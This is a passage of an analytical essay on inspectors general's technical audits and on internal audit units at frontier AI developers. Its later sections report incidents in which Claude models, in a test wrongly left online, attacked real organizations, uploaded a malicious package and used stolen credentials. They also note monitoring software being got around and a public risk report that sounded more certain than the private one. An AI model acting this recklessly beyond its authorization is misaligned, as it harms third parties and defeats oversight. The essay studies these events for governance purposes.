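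Missing documents may also be a sign of weak security, just as poor administration in Olken's Indonesian villages was associated with missing money. To find out, researchers would have to compare agencies' grades with the results of direct tests. The Interior Department provides one such comparison.

### Interior's passwords

KPMG rated Interior at Level 4 for identity and access management, which covers control over who can get into a department's systems. Five of the eight metrics were at Level 4, two at Level 3 and one at Level 2. Two of the Level 4 ratings were for requiring strong authentication, such as an identity card, from ordinary users and those with special privileges. Configuration management and data protection received only Level 3, so a manager with limited money might reasonably have worked on them before access control.

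In January 2023 the same inspector general's office published a test of the department's passwords. Its staff tried to break the passwords on 85,944 active accounts and succeeded with 18,174, or 21%. They broke 16% of all the passwords in the first 90 minutes. The accounts whose passwords they broke included 288 with special privileges and 362 that belonged to senior officials. The office spent less than $15,000 on equipment for the test.

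The most common password, used on 478 accounts, met the department's complexity rules, so an auditor who checked only compliance would have passed it. The office also found that 89% of the department's most important systems did not consistently require proof of identity beyond a password.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other. KPMG examined a sample of systems across 12 bureaus and offices, and its ratings refer to strong authentication on "applicable" systems. The department could have introduced identity cards widely while weak passwords still worked elsewhere. KPMG also judged the security program as a whole "not effective". The eight access metrics average 3.5, so evaluators using the current method would have had to decide whether that was good enough for Level 4. Still, KPMG had rated access control more highly than other areas, and the test showed that an intruder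 could have used about one account in five.

The password test is also easier to follow up. If the inspector general repeats it after the department changes its rules and the share falls from 21% to 2%, the passwords are stronger. A new policy document would not change the result unless people changed their passwords.

### Simulated attacks

The inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) also conducts or commissions penetration tests, in which authorized testers try to break into a system. Its *Summary Report of Prior Office of Inspector General Penetration Tests* (2025) covers tests of ten states' Medicaid systems between 2020 and 2022. The systems generally withstood unsophisticated threats, according to TechTarget, but the testers found outdated software and other gaps, and HHS OIG made 27 recommendations.

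HHS OIG has also tested security within its own department's leadership. For *HHS Office of the Secretary Needs to Improve Key Security Controls*, it oversaw a contractor that tested selected cloud systems in June and July 2022 under rules agreed in advance. HHS OIG also sent fake phishing emails to a limited number of people to see how they would respond. HHS OIG's *A Large Southeastern Hospital Could Improve Certain Security Controls* reported a weakness in a web application that outsiders could reach, and the hospital accepted all four recommendations.

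A successful break-in proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt proves much less. Suppose a system has five serious weaknesses, and testers have a 30% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find none is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

so about one such system in six would pass the test. Results also go out of date. The Medicaid tests were at least three years old when the summary appeared, and attackers may have improved since then.

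Testers also examine only the systems they choose. The yearly evaluations are broader, and can show that an agency lacks a complete list of its servers, as the personnel office did in 2015, which matters because testers can't test servers that nobody knows about. It makes sense to use the evaluations to decide where to test and the tests to find out how serious the problems are. A good evaluation grade alone is weak evidence that a system is secure.

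### The gas pipeline at Indian Point

The risk of an explosion is harder to test directly than the strength of a password. In 2014 a pipeline company wanted to run a 42-inch natural gas pipeline across the grounds of the Indian Point nuclear plant, about 24 miles north of New York City. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checked whether an explosion could endanger the plant and reported no significant additional risk. The energy regulator that had to approve the pipeline relied on this conclusion, and gas began to flow in January 2017.

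A member of the public had objected from the start. In a petition and later letters, he argued that operators could not close the pipeline's valves within three minutes of a rupture, the time the plant's owner had assumed, and that the NRC had used unsuitable software and departed from its own guidance. The NRC rejected his petition in September 2015. In February 2020, the NRC's inspector general published *Concerns Pertaining to Gas Transmission Lines*, which largely supported him.

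The investigators obtained the working papers of the NRC scientist who had done the calculations. He had made four for the point where the pipeline ran closest to the plant. In each, he estimated how far away equipment would have to be to survive an explosion.

| Calculation | Assumed release of gas | Credit for the pipeline's extra protection | Equipment inside the main security area | Important equipment outside it |
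|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maximum rate | None | Too close | Too close |
| 2 | Maximum rate | 65% | Too close | Too close |
| 3 | Average rate | None | Far enough | Too close |
| 4 | Average rate | 65% | Far enough | Far enough |

He stopped once a calculation gave an acceptable answer for everything. He had no data to support either the 65% credit or the average rate, and called both engineering judgment. His former branch chief told the investigators that this looked like working backward from a desired result. A senior manager objected to the credit because thicker pipe and concrete mats reduce the chance of a rupture but not the size of the explosion, and added that "engineering judgment does not mean winging it." The energy regulator had approved the pipeline believing that the NRC had given no such credit.

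For the rest of the technical work, the investigators consulted the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had created the software, and the pipeline's operator. NOAA said that the software was not meant for this kind of gas or this kind of break, and estimated that the NRC had understated the amount of flammable gas by about 9%. The operator said that closing the valves would take at least six minutes after it detected a leak and would seal off about 14 miles of pipe, compared with the 3 miles the NRC had assumed.

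NRC OIG therefore confirmed some flaws that the petitioner had already pointed out and found others itself. The petitioner had obtained some NRC documents through public records requests, but he could not question the scientist. The investigators could, and they learned that a follow-up calculation, which the NRC had described as covering an hour of escaping gas, covered only one minute. The petitioner had brought his own pipeline expert, so the investigators' main advantage over him was access to people and documents.

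The investigators had shown that the analysis was unsound, but not that the plant was unsafe. The NRC's chairman ordered a new review by experts who had not worked on the original. Doane (2020), the commission's executive director for operations, reported the results in *Concerns Pertaining to Gas Transmission Lines*. The team agreed that both the NRC and the plant's owner had used optimistic assumptions, but it concluded from its own evaluation that a rupture was unlikely and that the reactors would remain safe if one occurred.

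Doane accepted all the team's recommendations, asked that the owner revisit its assumptions and ordered changes to how the NRC documents and reviews such calculations. The inquiry had little effect on the original decision, since the pipeline had been in use for three years and the plant's two remaining reactors were already due to close. It will probably have a more lasting benefit for other plants, if NRC staff now check one another's calculations more carefully.

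### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA's inspector general examined a flaw that the agency itself had found. In late 2022 NASA flew its Orion spacecraft around the moon without a crew. When the capsule came back, engineers found more than 100 places where the heat shield had worn away differently than expected. NASA disclosed the problem months after the flight, according to SpaceNews. In January 2024 the agency postponed Artemis II, the first Orion flight with astronauts, partly because of the heat shield.

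NASA OIG's *NASA’s Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) followed in May. The auditors interviewed officials and technical experts, read documents and visited the launch site, but NASA's engineers had done the inspections and analysis. The auditors added detail and new photographs of the heat shield damage, and listed it with other problems from the flight, including 24 power distribution faults, erosion of the bolts between two parts of the spacecraft, and launch tower damage that cost over $26 million to repair.

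The first of the inspectors' six recommendations was that NASA should understand the cause of the heat shield damage before launching a crew. NASA agreed, but it was already looking for the cause, and its officials complained that the recommendations were redundant, according to an article reposted by ERPS, a rocketry society. That complaint seems fair for the heat shield but less convincing for some of the other recommendations, which dealt with problems that received less attention, such as unreadable data from the spacecraft and discarded hardware that NASA had failed to recover from the sea.

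In December 2024 NASA announced that it had identified the cause. It kept the existing heat shield for Artemis II but changed the spacecraft's planned path back through the atmosphere. The crew returned safely on April 10, 2026. NASA (2026) reported minimal loss of charred material, and Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* quotes the agency's statement that the shield had "performed as expected". A September news article, *It turns out that Orion’s much-maligned heat shield performed really well* (2026), was equally favorable.

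The condition of the shield is better evidence of safety than the crew's survival, because a single flight can land safely even when the risk of disaster is quite high, while a shield with little damage suggests there was some margin. The shield's condition doesn't show how much NASA OIG contributed. Public pressure may have made it harder for NASA to launch before it understood the problem, but NASA had postponed the flight four months before the report came out. A fair conclusion is that NASA's engineers found and solved the problem, and that the inspector general helped Congress and the public follow their work.

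### Audits of agencies' AI

Federal agencies now use AI for tasks ranging from searching documents to drafting medical notes. In December 2024, the Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of how the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were adopting AI for intelligence work. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general followed in January 2025 with a review of how the department governed its AI. The department had appointed a chief AI officer and issued guidance, but the auditors wanted stronger oversight and made 20 recommendations.

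Two audits examined specific AI tools and systems. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that clinicians at the Department of Veterans Affairs were using to help write patient records. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) covered AI across the Department of Agriculture.

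| Audit | Inventories and classification | Policies and governance | Tests of what the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice, December 2024 | – | Yes: how two agencies were adopting AI, and the obstacles | None among the main findings |
| Homeland Security, January 2025 | Yes: the list of AI uses | Yes: strategy, guidance and oversight | None among the main findings |
| Agriculture, May 2026 | Yes: 73 of 82 AI uses missing from cybersecurity records | Yes: outdated policies, missing safeguards | None among the main findings |
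| Veterans Affairs, June 2026 | Yes: chatbots not classified as high-impact | Yes: no central evaluation of output, weak tracking of errors | None among the main findings |

In its best-known result, the Agriculture cybersecurity inspection found that 73 of the department's 82 uses of AI (89%) lacked an authorization to operate, as ExecutiveGov reported. Like the missing authorizations at the personnel office, these gaps don't show whether any of the 73 would leak data or give wrong answers.

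The Veterans Affairs review came closer to assessing whether the tools are safe. As in Phoenix, VA OIG issued a warning before it had finished its review. Its *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum that MeriTalk dates to January 15, 2026, found a potential risk to patients because the department had no formal way to identify, track or resolve problems with the chatbots. The full review in June made three recommendations, according to VA OIG.

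The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had not classified its AI chatbots as "high-impact", the label for uses of AI that need extra safeguards, although clinicians were using them for patients' records. Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) adds that the department did not centrally evaluate the chatbots' output. FedScoop reported that a separate tool for drafting clinical notes, which the department was still piloting, seemed to have more governance.

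These findings are useful because a department can't learn from errors it doesn't track, and a doctor in one hospital won't hear about a mistake that another doctor caught. But the findings concern how the department watches for errors and don't measure how likely the draft on a doctor's screen is to leave out an allergy.

Auditors have good reasons to begin with governance. They can't test a tool that is missing from the agency's list, and many of these uses are new. Light's explanation for the dominance of compliance work also applies here. OMB had given agencies deadlines for AI policies and safeguards, so auditors had rules to check against. Nobody had given them an equally clear standard for how often a medical chatbot may be wrong.

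### What testing a clinical chatbot would involve

Suppose an inspector general's office randomly selects 200 patient visits and has the chatbot draft a note for each, using copies of the records with the names removed. Clinicians outside the department's AI program compare every draft with the full record and find a medically important error in 10 drafts, or 5%. With a sample this size, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 9%. That range is wide, but far more informative than knowing that the chatbot lacks a classification.

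Not every error in a draft reaches the patient's record, because the doctor is supposed to correct it first. The share of final notes with an uncorrected error would be

e × m

where e is the share of drafts with an important error and m is the share of those errors that doctors miss. If e is 5% and doctors miss one error in five, 1% of final notes would contain one. The auditors would need to measure both, since a chatbot that improved from 5% to 3% could still do more harm if doctors came to trust it and missed half of its mistakes. That would put errors in 1.5% of final notes.

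The office would also need to compare the chatbot with doctors who write their own notes. If those doctors make important errors in 3% of their notes, the chatbot is an improvement at either rate, but if they make them in only 0.5%, it is a danger. Because software companies update their models, the auditors would have to repeat the test or give the department a version to run after every update.

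An inspector general's office could do all of this, though it would cost more than reading policies, mainly because clinicians would have to review the drafts.

### Conditions for a technical finding

An inspector general's office needs people who know how to do technical tests. Interior's inspector general used its own staff for the password test, and HHS OIG has a dedicated cybersecurity team drawn from several parts of the office. Hiring outsiders can also work, as it did for HHS's cloud systems, if the office knows enough to choose the test and supervise it. The source of the expertise also matters. At NASA, the auditors relied on the agency's own engineers, so they were unlikely to discover a flaw that the engineers had missed. At Indian Point, the investigators consulted people outside the NRC and learned things that its managers did not know.

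The office also needs permission to test systems that people are using. Under CISA's instructions, the yearly metrics do not limit an inspector general's authority to evaluate systems whenever it sees a need. The testers and the agency still have to agree on rules, because a careless test could interrupt medical care or benefit payments. Those rules can limit what the testers find, so an agency should not be able to exclude its weakest systems.

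Being close to the agency may help an inspector general get access, but it can also mean that the inspector general's own office needs to be examined. The Interior Department's inspector general shares some computer infrastructure with the department, partly to have access to its data, and explains that it therefore included itself among the offices that KPMG examined. AI systems can complicate access further, because the agency may be renting them from a company. Auditors could test a system's answers through an ordinary user's account, but they might need the company's cooperation to find out why an answer is wrong.

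Staff and access achieve little if auditors check only whether a document exists. Agriculture's inspectors checked whether AI systems had authorizations and found that most did not, while Interior's inspector general tested whether its own staff could break the department's passwords. As with the vaccine refrigerators, an audit's official objective matters less than whether the auditors decide to measure something.

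Cost seems to be less of an obstacle to simple tests than one might expect. The equipment for the password test cost less than many offices would spend on two months of an auditor's salary. But larger examinations, such as a blast calculation or a review of flight control software, could take specialists months.

Testing whether a system works also requires an agreed definition of working. The NRC had a standard for safe distances, but its scientist could still change his assumptions until the result met it. An inspector general who tests a chatbot could do the same by dropping difficult cases or deciding afterwards that some errors are unimportant. The office should choose the cases, define what counts as a serious error and set an acceptable rate of such errors before anyone sees the chatbot's answers.

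## What the record suggests for an audit unit inside an AI developer

A company that builds AI models can test them more easily than a government department can test a chatbot it rents, because the company has the models, the computers and people who know how to run the tests. Its internal auditors would have less excuse than most inspectors general for checking only paperwork, but they might still do so because they would face some of the same incentives.

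### The proposal

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, was among the first to argue for such a unit at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. He means a corporate internal audit team, which assesses how well a company manages its risks and reports directly to the board, independently of senior managers. Most listed companies divide risk management into three "lines". The first line is the staff who build and sell the products, and they are responsible for the risks. The second line, made up of risk managers and compliance staff, supports and challenges the first. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs.

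A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the chief auditor tells it how far to trust that estimate. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, so without an auditor they may hear only what executives think the board wants to hear.

Besides checking procedures, Schuett's unit would look for tests the company had failed to run and worrying results that researchers had played down. It might hire outsiders to attack the company's security or, if it had the expertise, itself test whether a model deceives people. It would also check whether staff follow the company's safety policy. Schuett worries that they might treat it as a formality, because such policies can require a pause in development, which would be extremely costly. Employees could bring concerns to the unit in confidence.

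He concedes that the unit would slow the company down, that senior managers might informally gain control of it, and that few people know both AI and auditing.

The unit would report to a board above management, much as an inspector general's office reports to a legislature. It would resemble that office more closely if it also reported to a body outside the company, such as a regulator.

### What rules and pledges ask for

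The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows such a unit but doesn't require one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies that sign the code must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. An internal unit or an outside firm could do the assessment.

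California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance practices that put it into effect. As passed in 2025, it requires neither an internal audit unit nor an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

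Six companies went somewhat further in a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety and to hire external auditors, both by December 31. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January 2027 to review compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

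A team that monitors model safety sounds like part of the second line. The companies would still need a third line to check whether the monitoring works. They will also hire the external auditors themselves, and in the Indian pollution study, auditors hired by the companies they audited misreported emissions.

When Schuett updated his paper in 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks. Developers do disclose some internal reviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on the company's review process before it uses a model internally and on Claude's review of one risk assessment. Claude's review may catch mistakes, but it is hardly independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own product.

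### How far the comparison with inspectors general holds

The argument from inspectors general to an AI developer has three premises:

- The unit would hold a similar position to an inspector general's, inside the organization but reporting above its managers.
- Inspectors general lean toward compliance findings, which are quick to make, easy to count and cheap to act on.
- The unit would have the same reasons to lean that way.

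If all three are true, the unit would mostly find procedural lapses unless someone designed it to do otherwise.

An audit unit inside an AI developer would have weaker protection than an inspector general, who is protected by federal law, because the company could take away whatever protection it gave the unit. Congress knew for seven years that the waiting times reported by Veterans Affairs were unreliable and did not force a solution. A board that ignored its auditors would be under even less pressure, because the unit's reports would be confidential by default and nobody outside the company would know.

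On the other hand, a board can replace the chief executive, while Congress can remove an agency head only by impeachment. But the board's decision may not last. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, reportedly because members felt he had withheld information from them. He returned, and some of the board members had to resign. Schuett cautions that it is hard to tell whether an internal audit unit would have changed anything. Such a unit might at least have given the board independent evidence about what the board had not been told.

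The second premise is plausible, but no one has classified a large sample of inspectors general's findings to confirm it.

The third is partly true. An AI developer has no benefit or grant payments for auditors to question, so its audit unit could not justify its budget with large savings. This removes one incentive to do compliance work. But the unit would still need to show results, and findings are the easiest to count.

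Cost would also push it toward procedure. Gomez and colleagues compare three levels of audit:

| Level | What auditors examine | Cost | Delay to releases | How fast the results go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | What the model can do and whether its safeguards work | High | High | Fast |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | Medium | Medium | At a medium rate |
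| Governance | Who decides on releases, and who can stop them | Low | Low | Slowly |

They favor combining the levels and regard the durability of governance audits as an advantage. But governance audits stay valid for longer partly because they cover so little of the model, which changes fastest. An audit unit with a small budget and impatient colleagues would have good reason to start with the audits at the bottom of the table and never do the others.

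Inspectors general rarely examine anything that changes as quickly as AI models. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days. At that rate, a company audited yearly would release about three models between audits. Krywko argues in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that outside auditors' methods develop more slowly than the systems they evaluate. Auditors also lack agreed standards to check against. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several risk-management practices and hopes that new practices will eventually inform formal standards.

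An AI developer has hundreds of people who can test its software, whereas a government agency may have none. But many of those people built the system or work with those who did. If the audit unit borrows a safety researcher for three months, she will know where to look, but she may have to criticize the team she is about to rejoin.

The comparison with inspectors general is too pessimistic about technical audits. Many developers already have outsiders evaluate their models before release, so much of the equipment for these audits is in place. An auditor can also run a model a thousand times overnight, which is far easier than taking thermometers to vaccine clinics.

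### An open connection and a reckless model

Four incidents at Anthropic show how procedural and technical failures can occur together. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

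The open connection was a procedural failure. An auditor might have found it by trying to load a web page from inside the test environment, though this is an inference made in hindsight, and an audit unit might not have thought to try. An auditor who read only the documents could well have missed it, because according to the written instructions there was no internet access. The environment belonged to another company, Irregular, as Anthropic had disclosed in July. AI developers rely on outside firms such as Irregular to evaluate their models, so an audit unit would have to check the company's testers as well as its own staff.

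The models' conduct was a separate problem that no check of the network settings could have revealed. Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized this.

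In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and TechSpot quotes its phrase "failure of operational security". By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. If an auditor had recorded an open connection in July and marked the finding as fixed once the connection was closed, the more worrying problem, the models' behavior, would have remained.

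A related incident separates the two problems more clearly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so an auditor looking for accidental connections would have found nothing wrong.

An audit unit doing behavioral tests might not have given warning. Anthropic's own pre-release tests had not, even though the company has many more people working on them than an audit unit is likely to have. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and an auditor might not have thought to try one either.

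The way the fourth incident came to light is more encouraging for auditors. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The company noticed that it had missed some transcripts only while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models and was going to investigate the incidents independently. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others of similar severity. Anthropic seems to have discovered the gap because it was preparing for an outside review, before the reviewer had found anything. An internal unit might have the same effect if staff expected it to check their work, but the effect would depend on how much they thought the unit's opinion mattered.

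### A dispute over how fast AI speeds up research

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what can happen when someone with access examines the substance of a safety claim. The section, another part of Anthropic's August report, assessed the danger that AI might speed up AI research faster than people could manage the risks. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

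*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

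An auditor with both documents, even one who was not an AI researcher, could have pointed out before publication that the public statement sounded more certain than the private one behind it. Deciding whether the speedup really was below two would have been much harder. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on their wider assessment, using unpublished test scores, training data and interviews. Most concluded that by October Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

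METR is an outside organization, so this is not evidence of what an internal unit would have found, but it does suggest how much access matters. In October METR had also reviewed the risk report's section on misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). For that review, METR worked only from the company's internal report, so it could judge whether the argument was coherent but could not check the underlying data.

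An internal unit would have two advantages over METR. It could review a risk report before publication, whereas METR's November review appeared almost four months after the date the report covered. It could also show the board all the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern would not apply to showing it to directors. But an internal auditor usually could not tell the public that it disagreed with the company, as METR could.

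### Is a procedural audit worth having?

Supporters of procedural audits can point out that many of these failures were procedural. By Anthropic's own account, the four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the risk report, notes that one of the company's classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a coverage gap that went unnoticed for 11 months. An auditor who sent a few forbidden requests every month might have noticed it much sooner, without a theory of how the model thinks. Such checks require few resources, and a company that can't keep its test environments offline is unlikely to handle harder tasks well.

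The opposing view is that a clean procedural audit reassures people about things the auditors never examined. At the Office of Personnel Management, new authorizations relied on inadequate tests, and the FAA and Boeing followed the established process when they certified the 737 MAX. Schuett notes that the first developer with an internal audit unit would probably get good publicity. That publicity would not depend on whether the auditors tested a model. Schuett also mentions a long-standing worry that an organization's legitimacy may depend more on having an audit than on what the audit contains.

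The case for procedural audits seems stronger, provided that every report to the board lists what nobody tested. A director who reads "all 14 test environments were offline; we did not examine what the models would do if one were not" knows what to ask next. If she reads only the first half, she may be worse off than with no report. Auditors could also treat a procedural failure as a reason to test behavior. If they found an open network connection, they would ask the technical staff to show what each model does when it has one.

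### Measuring whether the unit works

A board needs a way to tell whether its auditors find the problems that matter. Judging them by the number of findings encourages them to report trivial problems, and judging them by closure rates encourages them to recommend easy fixes. Three other measures would be more informative: the share of deliberately planted flaws that the unit detects, the share of fixed problems that return, and the time from a finding to a verified fix.

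Suppose an AI developer's audit unit reports 137 findings in a year. The board has also had an outside team plant 20 flaws without telling the unit. Twelve are procedural, such as a release without a required signature, and eight are technical, such as a monitor that ignores one type of file.

| | Procedural | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings | 132 | 5 |
| Planted flaws detected | 11 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
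| Fixed problems that had returned six months later | 4 of 40 retested | 2 of 5 retested |
| Median time from finding to verified fix | 3 weeks | 14 weeks |

The 137 findings make the unit look busy, but the other rows show that it is good at paperwork and poor at technical problems. If it detects real flaws about as often as planted ones, the board can also estimate how many real flaws there are:

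total ≈ real findings ÷ share of planted flaws detected

For procedural flaws, this gives a total of 132 ÷ (11/12) = 144, so the unit missed about 12. For technical flaws, it gives a total of 5 ÷ (2/8) = 20, so the unit missed about 15, three times as many as it found.

That estimate is very rough because it rests on only eight planted technical flaws. The unit's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%, which would put the total between eight and more than 150. A larger problem is that people can plant only the flaws they think of. If Anthropic's testers had not imagined an exercise with mixed signals and no permitted solution, a team planting flaws might not have imagined one either. The team must also avoid doing real damage, for example by working on copies of the systems. There is a partial precedent. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside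 Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and found ways around it.

Counting repeat failures shows whether fixes last, but it requires a decision about what counts as the same failure. By the time auditors return, the company may have replaced the model. They can run the same test on its successor, as Anthropic did after the break-ins. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A yes-or-no count would show a repeat failure but not the improvement, so the unit should also report the rates. The rates may still mislead, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Reviews of written arguments are even harder to compare. METR (2026) had already reviewed the section on automated research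 in Anthropic's February report and expected the company to revise it. To call the August dispute a repeat, someone would have to show that the review and the dispute concerned the same weakness.

If the audit unit measures the time to a verified fix, meaning one that has passed a test, managers can't count a problem as fixed by making a promise or issuing a new policy. But if the company's own engineers choose the test, they may pick one they know they can pass, so the auditors should specify it when they report the finding. They should also count problems that are still open, because the median time for completed fixes leaves out the slowest ones.

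Time to a verified fix is also counted from when someone notices a failure, which is too late. If a classifier stops working on January 1, an auditor notices on October 1 and engineers repair it by October 15, the recorded time is 14 days, although the company was exposed for 287. Recording when each failure began would correct this, but engineers can't always work out the date, and the measure would still leave out failures nobody has found.
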